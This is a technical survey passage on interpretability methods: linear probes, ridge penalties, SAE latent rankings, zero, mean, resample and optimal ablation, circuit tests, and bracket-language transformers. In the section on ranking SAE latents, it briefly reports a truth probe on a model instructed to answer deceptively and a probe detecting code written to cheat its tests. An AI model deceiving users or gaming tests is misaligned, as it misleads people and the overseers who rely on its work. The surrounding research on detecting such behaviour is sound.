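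Probe accuracy depends on the ratio of a feature's size a to the noise s along its direction, but the variance the feature contributes is a². Two features with 99% probe accuracy both have a ratio of 2.33. If the noise along one feature's direction is ten times smaller than along the other's, its a is also ten times smaller, and its variance is 100 times smaller. The easy and hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' MLP have such a gap in variance.

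Small differences between accuracies near 100% may also be due to chance. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from 99.4%.

### Margin, sample efficiency and noise

The margin, or how far examples lie from the probe's decision boundary, keeps changing after accuracy reaches its limit. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that accuracy tracks whether a linear boundary can separate the classes, while the margin measures how far apart they are. In Wilam's probes, the median margin rose from 13.8 after 4 billion training tokens to 16.5 after 84 billion, then fell to 14.8 by the end. A raw margin grows whenever the activations grow, so researchers should divide it by the spread within each class. In the simple model, this ratio is a/s.

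Probes can also differ in sample efficiency. Two probes may both reach 99% accuracy with 100,000 examples, but one may need only 100. The online code measures this difference because poor predictions early in training make the code longer, so it can separate features whose probes have the same final accuracy.

A third option is to add noise to the test activations until the probe fails. Reblitz-Richardson defines critical noise as the smallest standard deviation, from a fixed list, at which accuracy drops below 60%. In the simple model, noise with standard deviation q changes the accuracy to Φ(a/√(s² + q²)). When s is small, accuracy falls to 60% at q ≈ 4a. The critical noise is then about 12 for the French feature and 2 for the bracket feature, the same six-to-one ratio as their coefficients. For features that are already easy to read, noise tolerance therefore mostly measures size, and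 it has the same limits as size as evidence about a feature's role.

Critical noise also depends on the scale of the activations. In OLMo-2 1B, activations in late layers are about eight times as large as in early ones. After 36,000 training steps, late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as early ones, but only about twice as much once Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to each layer's activations. Unscaled, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after accuracy levelled off at about 95%, but with scaling it hardly changed, from 13.8 to 15.0.

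Some differences remain after this correction. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of the model, one on moral tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three. The scaled critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. This suggests that its encoding is less robust, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the difference between this copy and the one trained on tales runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

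### Probes with and without a penalty

A probe that predicts new data well may still point in a direction the network ignores. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) traces this to how researchers fit linear regressions. Ordinary least squares minimizes only the prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights.

To see what the penalty does, take the principal components of the activations. The coordinates along them are uncorrelated, so the best weight for each component does not depend on the others. Let zⱼ be the activation's coordinate along one component on example j, and fⱼ the feature's value, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w on that component minimizes

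Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives wΣzⱼ² + λw = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n)

Without the penalty, a direction with very little variance can get a large weight even if its covariance with the feature is tiny. A direction unrelated to the feature will still have some covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_zσ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Its unpenalized weight is therefore about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

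Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across 8,000 inputs. The network uses one of two directions and ignores the other, which covaries with the feature only by chance.

| | Direction the network uses | Direction it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of activations | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the feature | 1 | 0.00011 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

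The unpenalized probe puts most of its weight on the direction the network ignores. This barely affects its predictions, because activations vary little along that direction, but it does affect interventions. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 moves the activation 0.85 along the ignored direction and only 0.19 along the one the network uses.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a four-layer transformer of width 64, trained to predict tokens from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The probes estimated these three probabilities from the activations. The researchers then edited the activations along each probe's directions to represent different probabilities, and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for those probabilities.

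For reference, they also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions by optimizing the results of interventions. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B, they probed for a person's year of birth and copied the value along the probe's direction from one person's activation to another's.

| Model | Method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
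|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In the small transformer, the unpenalized probe's prediction error was about 40 times lower than the ridge probe's, but its intervention error was about 100 times higher. On new sequences, the unpenalized probe still predicted about ten times better, and editing along its directions still had almost no effect, so a held-out prediction test would not have caught the problem. In Llama-2-7B, a held-out test did catch it, because the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

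The researchers used every possible sequence of one to eight tokens, so chance covariance cannot explain the main result for the small transformer. They do not identify the source of the covariance. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. That variance may be little more than rounding error. If so, discarding near-constant directions before fitting might help as much as a penalty.

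In Llama-2-7B, the ridge probe largely ignored the top principal component, which had about 6,700 times as much variance as the probe's own direction, so the probe did not succeed just by following variance. Too large a penalty also made interventions worse, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention error. *RAPTOR* (2026), which also adjusts a penalty to find steering directions, chooses it by validation accuracy.

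The derivation shows how unpenalized probes go wrong, but it doesn't show that ridge probes find the directions a network uses. The evidence for that comes from two models, and in Llama-2-7B the best ridge probe only halved the intervention error. The researchers also chose λ using the same measure they used to compare the probes. This favours ridge somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a hundredfold gap.

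A ridge penalty also makes a probe's R² depend on the feature's variance. With λ/n = 1.25, as in the example above, R² would be 0.98 for the French feature but only 0.30 for the bracket feature, compared with 0.999 and 0.96 without a penalty. Ranking features by R² with the same penalty for each therefore partly ranks them by variance.

### Ranking SAE latents with a probe

The derivation covers linear regression, but logistic probes can be just as sensitive to the penalty. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to classify whether a statement is true, and training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried. They then ranked SAE latents by their weight in each probe. The top 30 latents for the unpenalized probe and the top 30 for the most heavily penalized probe had only about four in common.

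Their main experiment used a truth probe without an adjustable penalty, on a version of Gemma 2 9B instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, where dᵢ is the latent's direction. They also ranked them by sensitivity, the average size of the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits with respect to the latent's coefficient. The two top-100 lists had 12 latents in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, but the rank correlation over the whole dictionary was only 0.10.

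The researchers then removed 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They also measured the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Latents removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and coefficient together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
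| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the most aligned latents changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the latents high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect them.

The main problem seems to be that the ranking ignores how strongly latents fire. A latent contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's reading, where fᵢ is its coefficient, so a well-aligned latent that rarely fires contributes little. The sensitivity ranking also omits the coefficient, which attribution patching includes, and uses only the gradient. The small overlap is therefore between two incomplete rankings. The set chosen by both alignment and coefficient had the largest effect, so a probe can help to find latents that affect behaviour.

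The result comes from one layer of one model, which is much larger than the small transformers considered here. In a set of 800 statements, removing latents high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", so these latents push the model towards answering "True". Removing them also lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%.

The method also fails if the SAE does not preserve the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to cheat its tests, and the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the most aligned latents flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the original activations.

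## Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is a more direct test than probing of whether the network uses an activation. But a transformer has no "off" value to replace the activation with, because later components process any value in the same way. The measured effect therefore depends on the replacement the researcher chooses.

### The replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacements and proposes a new one, optimal ablation. A change in the output means something different under each replacement.

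| Ablation | Value written | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The model depends on the activation, including any part that is the same for every input |
| Mean, over all tokens | The average over a dataset | The model depends on how the activation varies |
| Mean, per position | The average at the same position in the text | The model depends on variation that position does not explain |
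| Resample | The value from another input, chosen at random | The output changes when the activation belongs to a different input |
| Counterfactual | The value from a copy of the input with one property changed | The model uses the activation for that property |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the output closest to the original | No constant can replace the activation on these inputs |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the changed copy shares most of its tokens with the original input, so its activation can still carry information about the original. Adding random noise to an activation, another common method, is partial for a similar reason.

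Optimal ablation needs a more exact definition. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output when the activation is set to a. The replacement is

a* = the a that minimizes E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where E is the average over inputs from the task and L is a measure of how far apart two outputs are. Li and Janson use the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

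No other total ablation can have a smaller effect on average. Let g(a) be the average loss with the constant a. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, the average loss is the average of g over the values drawn, which can't be smaller than the minimum of g.

### The differences for a linear readout

Suppose a later component reads a feature's coefficient f with a weight of 1, and the ablation replaces f with c. The reading changes by f − c. Let f have mean m and variance V, and let c be independent of the input, with mean μ and variance U. The difference f − c then has mean m − μ and variance V + U, so the expected squared change is

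E(f − c)² = V + U + (m − μ)²

Zero ablation sets μ and U to 0, which gives V + m². Mean ablation sets μ to m and U to 0, which gives V. Resampling draws c from the same distribution as f, so μ = m and U = V, which gives 2V.

Squared change is a sensible measure because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes in the logits. The table compares a feature whose coefficient is either 5 or 3 with the French feature from the two-feature example at the start, whose coefficient is either 3 or −3. Each feature takes its two values equally often.

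| Coefficient | m | V | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ± 1 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 ± 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The first feature scores almost twice as high as the French one under zero ablation, but only a ninth as high under the other two methods. Of the first feature's 17 units under zero ablation, 16 come from the part of its coefficient that is the same whether or not the property is present. A fixed bias of 4 in the readout could replace that part. A feature can therefore look strong under zero ablation just because its average coefficient is far from zero.

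When the readout is linear and its weights are fixed, resampling gives exactly twice the effect of mean ablation for every feature, so the two methods rank the features the same way. If their rankings differ in a real network, something nonlinear is involved.

The average reading of the first feature over inputs falls by 4 under zero ablation but does not change under mean ablation or resampling, where increases and decreases cancel. A researcher who averages the signed change in one fixed logit could therefore conclude that a feature has no effect even when it changes every prediction.

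Rare features have a mean close to zero, so zero and mean ablation produce nearly the same expected squared change, and resampling produces about twice as much. If a coefficient is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, the expected squared change is 1.00 under zero ablation, 0.99 under mean ablation and 1.98 under resampling. Zero ablation only affects tokens where the feature is present, but half of the change under resampling comes from tokens where the feature is absent and resampling inserts it from the donor. Resampling therefore also measures how much a false occurrence matters.

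For a yes-or-no feature, a counterfactual donor always has the opposite value, while a random donor often has the same one. Flipping the first feature in the table changes its coefficient by 2, which is a squared change of 4. Resampling it gives an average squared change of 2, because half the donors have the same value and leave the coefficient unchanged.

V is the sum of the variance within positions and the variance between the positions' averages. Ablating with an overall mean removes both, while ablating with a separate mean for each position removes only the first. A coefficient that depends only on position therefore has an effect of V with the overall mean and 0 with per-position means. Per-position means also need enough data at each position. Li and Janson note that if only one prompt in a dataset reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. They avoid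 this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### What nonlinear layers add

Later components usually respond to an activation nonlinearly. For example, one neuron might compute ReLU(f − 4) and another ReLU(4 − f), where f is the earlier coefficient that is always 5 or 3. The table gives the expected squared change in three outputs.

| Output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
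|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 17 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(f − 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ReLU(f − 4) + ReLU(4 − f) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the linear output, the best constant is the mean, as Li and Janson show for linear models in general. For the single neuron, it is 4.5, which puts the neuron's output halfway between its two real values. The sum of the two neurons is 1 on every real input, so it doesn't depend on the feature. Zero and mean ablation still change the sum, because the coefficient is never 0 or 4 on real inputs.

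The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied in GPT-2 cause the same problem. They are very large but rare, so if the other tokens average about zero, the overall mean along their direction is about 42, a value that hardly any token has. The rest of the activation's variation has a typical size of about 64, so setting an ordinary token's value along this direction to 42 is a large change. A per-position mean avoids most of this problem where the large values occur at the first token.

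Zeroing many components also reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and changes all the logits together. In the raw logits of the released GPT-2, removing components that support a token appeared to raise its logit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) therefore measures the margin between the predicted token's logit and its closest competitor's.

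Resampling avoids impossible values, but it can insert a wrong answer. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the activation carried, from spoofing, the effect of false information that the replacement brings in. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers, relies entirely on one activation, and gives the right answer a probability of 99%. If the activation were lost and the model gave each answer 50%, the KL divergence from the original prediction would be 0.64 nats. If the other answer's activation were copied in, the model would give the wrong answer 99%, and the divergence would be 4.5 nats. Random resampling copies in the other answer's activation half the time, so the average divergence is 2.25 nats, three and a half times the divergence from deletion alone.

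Resampling also usually produces a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, even though each inserted value comes from a real input. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can almost always be worked out from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron alone nearly always produces such a combination.

### Six ablations of the same components

Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in the prompt with random ones.

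| Ablation | Average KL divergence | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

If the readouts were linear and the loss were squared error, optimal and mean ablation would be identical. Here the average effect of optimal ablation is less than a tenth as large as that of mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the input than the mean does.

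The definition guarantees the low average, so that average isn't evidence that optimal ablation ranks components correctly. The correlation of 0.907 is better evidence, since nobody fitted the constants to match the counterfactual results. The two methods give nearly the same effect size for the median component, but the average effect is more than eight times larger under counterfactual ablation. A few components must account for most of that gap, probably ones that carry names, where substituting a different name disrupts the model's output more than removing the name does.

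### Swapping in content and taking it away

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared resample and zero ablation on the same components and treated the difference as a separate measurement. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, each layer's attention heads and each layer's MLP, and intervened at the last token of the prompt. For resampling, they chose each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in how confidently the model answered and how much each layer contributed. They measured the squared change in the margin between the correct answer and a wrong one, divided by twice the margin's variance.

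On questions of fact, replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output from another prompt did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it. This layer ranked ninth of the 24 groups under zero ablation and first under the swap-based method. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Copying in the layer's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place in the model's predictions.

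Under the formulas for the linear readout, resampling does more damage than zero ablation when 2V > V + m², that is, when the variance exceeds the squared mean. Guo and colleagues derive much the same condition for whole activation vectors. They call the varying part content and the constant part substrate, and use the sign of the difference in damage between the two ablations to tell which part is larger.

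But for a fixed linear readout, the ratio 2V/(V + m²) cannot exceed 2. A ratio of 2.31 therefore suggests that later layers respond nonlinearly to the wrong content, unless the excess is due to chance. Another experiment supports this. When the researchers swapped the first MLP layer's output but held the later layers' outputs at their original values, 82% of the effect disappeared, so most of the effect depended on how later layers processed the change.

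They also compared resampling with mean ablation, and again resampling did more damage. This check adds little because, with a linear readout, resampling always does twice as much damage as mean ablation, whatever the balance of content and substrate.

The choice of donor determines which content the swap tests. In another set of prompts, each with a subject and a relation (such as a person and "is a citizen of"), swapping the first MLP layer had an effect of 0.214 when the donor differed in both, 0.172 when it had the same subject, and 0.081 when it had the same relation. At this position, the layer therefore mainly carries information about the relation. For the attention heads in layer 9, a donor with the same subject reduced the effect from 0.067 to 0.014, so those heads mainly carry information about the subject.

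The balance also depends on the task. On IOI, zeroing the first MLP layer did more damage than swapping it.

### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

Researchers often ablate many components at once to test a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to account for one behaviour. They can ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour stops, or ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour continues.

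Oskin did both in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained from scratch. The model has 46,080 components, counting each MLP neuron and each output channel of an attention head as one. For each prediction, Oskin selected the components that contributed most to the predicted token's logit, typically a few dozen.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the circuit changes the prediction | 81% | 74% | 75% |
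| Keeping only the circuit preserves the prediction | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement changed the results by no more than seven points in the removal test, but by a factor of eleven in the test that kept only the circuit.

One reason is that removing the circuit overwrites a few dozen values, while keeping only the circuit overwrites nearly all 46,080. Under resampling, the replacement values come from an input with a different next token, and together they can easily outweigh the circuit's effect.

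Zero ablation also makes the test easier to pass. In this model, the contributions that lower the predicted token's logit add up to about twenty times the net contribution in its favour. In a normal run, other contributions cancel nearly all of them. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these negative contributions too, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. For 12% of predictions, the model still chose the same token even with every component at that position set to zero.

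Small sufficient circuits can also exist without zero ablation. In a separate search for the smallest set of components that preserves each prediction, Oskin found a median of 16 components when zeroing the rest and 18 when replacing them with a linear approximation of each layer's usual output. A search for a sufficient set can find one with either replacement, but a circuit chosen another way may preserve the prediction under only one of them.

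Li and Janson found a similar dependence in circuits for IOI. They searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each ablation method. The circuit found with optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the one found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

### Position, granularity and the definition of the task

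The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify in circuit experiments. The others are:

- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons or features);
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only its connection to one later component;
- which token positions to ablate;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
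- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested a known circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. The score was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names with only the circuit intact, as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. The original study reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at specified positions. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they used resampling, and also when they ablated everything outside the circuit at every position. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the scores substantially. With specified positions, the median score was then well over 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

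The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than dividing one average by the other. The average hid large differences between prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Keeping whole components instead of single connections can make an even larger difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections in the circuit.

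In a model with a known mechanism, the replacement value can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves this connection unchanged, and a circuit that excludes it still works perfectly. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit then needs the connection. In the linear readout's terms, this connection has zero V and nonzero m².

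An earlier benchmark tested three resampling-based search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

The same ambiguity affects real tasks. The correct next word in every IOI prompt is a name, so whatever makes the model produce a name is constant across the dataset. Zero ablation can reveal that part of the computation, but mean ablation and resampling within the dataset leave it intact and test only how the model chooses between names.

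### When a conclusion depends on one method

Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiments show how a small effect can depend on the type of ablation. They tested whether a model copies rare and common tokens with different circuits by searching for circuits separately in four bands of token frequency and in a mixed control set. Some connections appeared in only one band's circuits. The researchers added these to the connections shared by all the circuits and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others.

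Under resampling, the improvement was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points larger on the connections' own band, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Under zero ablation, the difference was at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artefact of resampling. They drew the replacement tokens in their corrupted inputs from the same frequency band, so the inserted activations may still have been typical of that band.

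Zero ablation reduced accuracy in the larger models nearly to chance, which made any difference hard to detect. The mean-ablation result is more useful because the circuits still reached 14% to 68% accuracy. An effect of two or three points that appears under only one type of replacement is poor evidence of specialized circuits, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the advantage is zero. Other tests in the same study, including swaps of internal activations between bands, also found no reliable sign of such circuits.

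In other cases, zero and mean ablation lead to the same conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, larger than the small transformers considered here. They zeroed the attention heads and MLP layers in one task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. On average, accuracy fell only 0.7 percentage points more on the circuit's own task than on the other tasks, or 5.4 points more when they chose the circuits with a second scoring method. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so the constant part of the activations is unlikely to explain why the circuits were so unspecific.

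### The case for each method

Zero ablation needs no dataset, is easy to reproduce, and has the same effect as pruning the component from the model. The usual objection that zero is an arbitrary value is much weaker for an SAE latent, because zero means that the latent is inactive, as it is on most tokens. The objection is also weaker for a ReLU neuron, but zero often has no such meaning for an attention head or a direction in the residual stream. Training with dropout would teach a model to treat zero as missing information, but Li and Janson warn that it would also encourage the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes the model harder to interpret.

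Mean ablation leaves the constant part of the activation in place, so the comparison measures only the effect of variation around the mean. It is the best choice when later layers respond roughly linearly. It gives the same result every time, unlike resampling, which needs many donors for a stable average. However, the mean depends on the dataset and can be a value the model never produces.

Resampling inserts only values that occur in practice, so in the two-neuron example it was the only standard method that correctly found no effect. It is also the most likely to add wrong information, so a large effect can mean either that the model relies on the activation or that a wrong value easily disrupts its output. Counterfactual donors reduce this ambiguity by changing only one property, but someone has to design the pairs, and it isn't obvious how to do this for many behaviours.

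Optimal ablation needs no such pairs and gives the lowest estimate of a component's importance of any total ablation. A large effect is therefore strong evidence that the model's performance depends on the activation varying. The method requires a separate optimization for each component, and the constant it fits is specific to the task. When a researcher ablates thousands of connections at once and fits all the constants together, the constants may also contribute to the performance attributed to the circuit, for example by making common answers more likely.

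Zero and mean ablation are worth reporting together when measuring the strength of a single feature. If the readout is linear, their effects differ by m², the contribution of the constant part, and resample ablation should have twice the effect of mean ablation. Adding resample ablation therefore provides a check for nonlinearity.

### What agreement between methods establishes

If zero, mean and resample ablation all show a large effect, neither the constant part of the activation nor one unusual replacement value can fully explain it. If a feature also ranks above others under all three, the ranking doesn't depend on which one the researcher used.

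Agreement between the three methods doesn't show that the model uses the feature a researcher has in mind, because each method also overwrites any other features in the chosen activation. Resampling from a donor that differs in one known property, as in the experiment with subjects and relations, gives better evidence.

The ablation methods can also share an error from an earlier step, such as the choice of circuit. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods to choose circuits for the same task, and the circuits had only 23% of their combined components in common. Repeating an ablation with another replacement value can't show whether the circuit was a good choice.

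When zero, mean and resample ablation all show a small effect, the result is harder to interpret than when they all show a large one. Other components may compensate for the missing one whatever value replaces it, and the same information may remain elsewhere in the activation. A small effect under optimal ablation shows that a constant can replace the activation on the inputs tested, with the rest of the network intact. The activation may still be essential on other inputs or when other components are also removed.

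## Testing whether a decodable feature is used: transformers trained on brackets

Researchers often test a single feature, rather than a whole head or layer, by training a probe for it, deleting the probe's direction from the residual stream, and checking whether the model can still do its task. Two 2026 studies used this method on networks trained on strings of brackets and reached different conclusions about whether the result is informative.

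### What a bracket model needs to know

In a balanced string such as ([{}]), brackets close in the reverse of their opening order. Such strings form a Dyck language. Nesting depth is the number of brackets still open, which after each symbol of the example is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it alone determines which closing bracket can come next. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. A researcher can calculate all three exactly at every position and work out which of them a correct prediction depends on.

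To name the next closing bracket, a model needs the top of the stack. Whether it also needs depth depends on how it finds that bracket. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that a two-layer transformer can find it by using depth. In their construction, a head in the first layer attends equally to all symbols so far and averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. At position i this gives dᵢ/i, where dᵢ is the depth. The rest of the layer turns the result into a vector u(dᵢ) of length 1 that is different for every depth. In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to and including itself the score

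20D² u(dᵢ)·u(dⱼ) + 2oⱼ + j/n

where D is the maximum depth, n is the length of the string, and oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. If the two depths are equal, the inner product is 1. If they differ, it is lower by more than 1/(10D²), which costs more than 2 points. An opening bracket at the current depth therefore always scores highest, and the term j/n selects the latest one. After ([] the depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket has to be round.

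Once the model has looked up the last unclosed bracket, it can predict the matching closing bracket without using depth. It still needs depth to determine whether another bracket can open, because none can open at the maximum depth. Trained models may work differently, but the construction shows that deleting depth information can have very different effects before and after the lookup.

### Deleting directions and masking attention

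In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and a residual stream of 16 to 64 dimensions. The models predicted the next symbol in strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 10. Four harder versions of the task had up to 40 types or a maximum depth of 18. The main score was long-distance accuracy, which covers only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The models scored between 98.2% and 100% on the basic task.

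Attention in the first layer was spread broadly, while the second layer put about 98% or more of its weight on the top of the stack. This pattern resembles the construction by Yao and colleagues. Masking the connection to the top of the stack lowered long-distance accuracy on the harder tasks by 0.967, from nearly 1, while masking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The remaining attention weights still add up to 1 after masking, so the head reads other brackets instead, and this wrong information may cause some of the drop. Even so, these models almost certainly get the bracket type through the connection to the top of the stack.

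Activation patching located the same step. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing one, then copied in the residual stream from the unchanged string at the position of the prediction. This restored the correct answer completely when done after the second layer's attention, but not at all when done before it. They point out that the complete recovery follows from the architecture, because after the last attention layer a prediction depends only on the residual stream at its own position. The lack of recovery before that layer is the informative result, because it indicates that the type of the matching bracket had not yet reached this position.

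Deleting probe directions had much less effect. On the harder tasks, linear probes recovered 71% to 89% of the variance in depth, but deleting the depth direction did not lower accuracy at all. For distance, the researchers deleted subspaces of increasing size from a 64-dimensional residual stream:

| Dimensions deleted | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
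| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

They conclude that the models encode depth and distance but don't need these directions to make predictions. The evidence on distance is weak because probes could hardly read it. Predicted and true distance correlated at only 0.35, and R² was −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average. Random subspaces probably did more damage than the distance probe's directions because they overlapped with the directions that carry the bracket type, while the probe's directions mostly did not.

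The same study contains evidence that the deleted directions have a role. An attention weight depends on the inner product of a query from the attending position and a key from the attended position. When the researchers removed the probe directions from the queries and keys, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They infer that the attention mechanism probably uses the information that the probes decode. They do not report a random control, which this test needs because deleting eight random dimensions from the residual stream had already reduced accuracy by almost half.

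They also trained the same architecture on simple English sentences, where the model had to choose a singular or plural verb to match a subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. All four seeds reached at least 99.2% accuracy. Masking the second-layer connection from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four models. The fourth did part of the lookup in the first layer, and failed once the connection was masked in both layers. This replicates the attention result well. The evidence that the models ignore a decodable feature is weaker. It consists of a probe for the number of distracting nouns that failed on shifted data, which is a result about decoding, and the task didn't require this number anyway.

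### The refit check

In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang argues that deleting a probe's direction cannot show whether a model needs a feature, whatever happens to the model's accuracy, because the deletion usually leaves the feature in the activations. Jiang tested this by training a new probe after each deletion. In a four-layer transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy for depth was 100% both before and after the deletion. Across three tasks, five architectures and four seeds, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the old probe's in 58 of 60 networks. A probe for a feature with K classes has K − 1 independent directions, and the feature could still be decoded even after Jiang deleted all of them.

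For example, suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, so the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second. Either way, y is still there, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs it.

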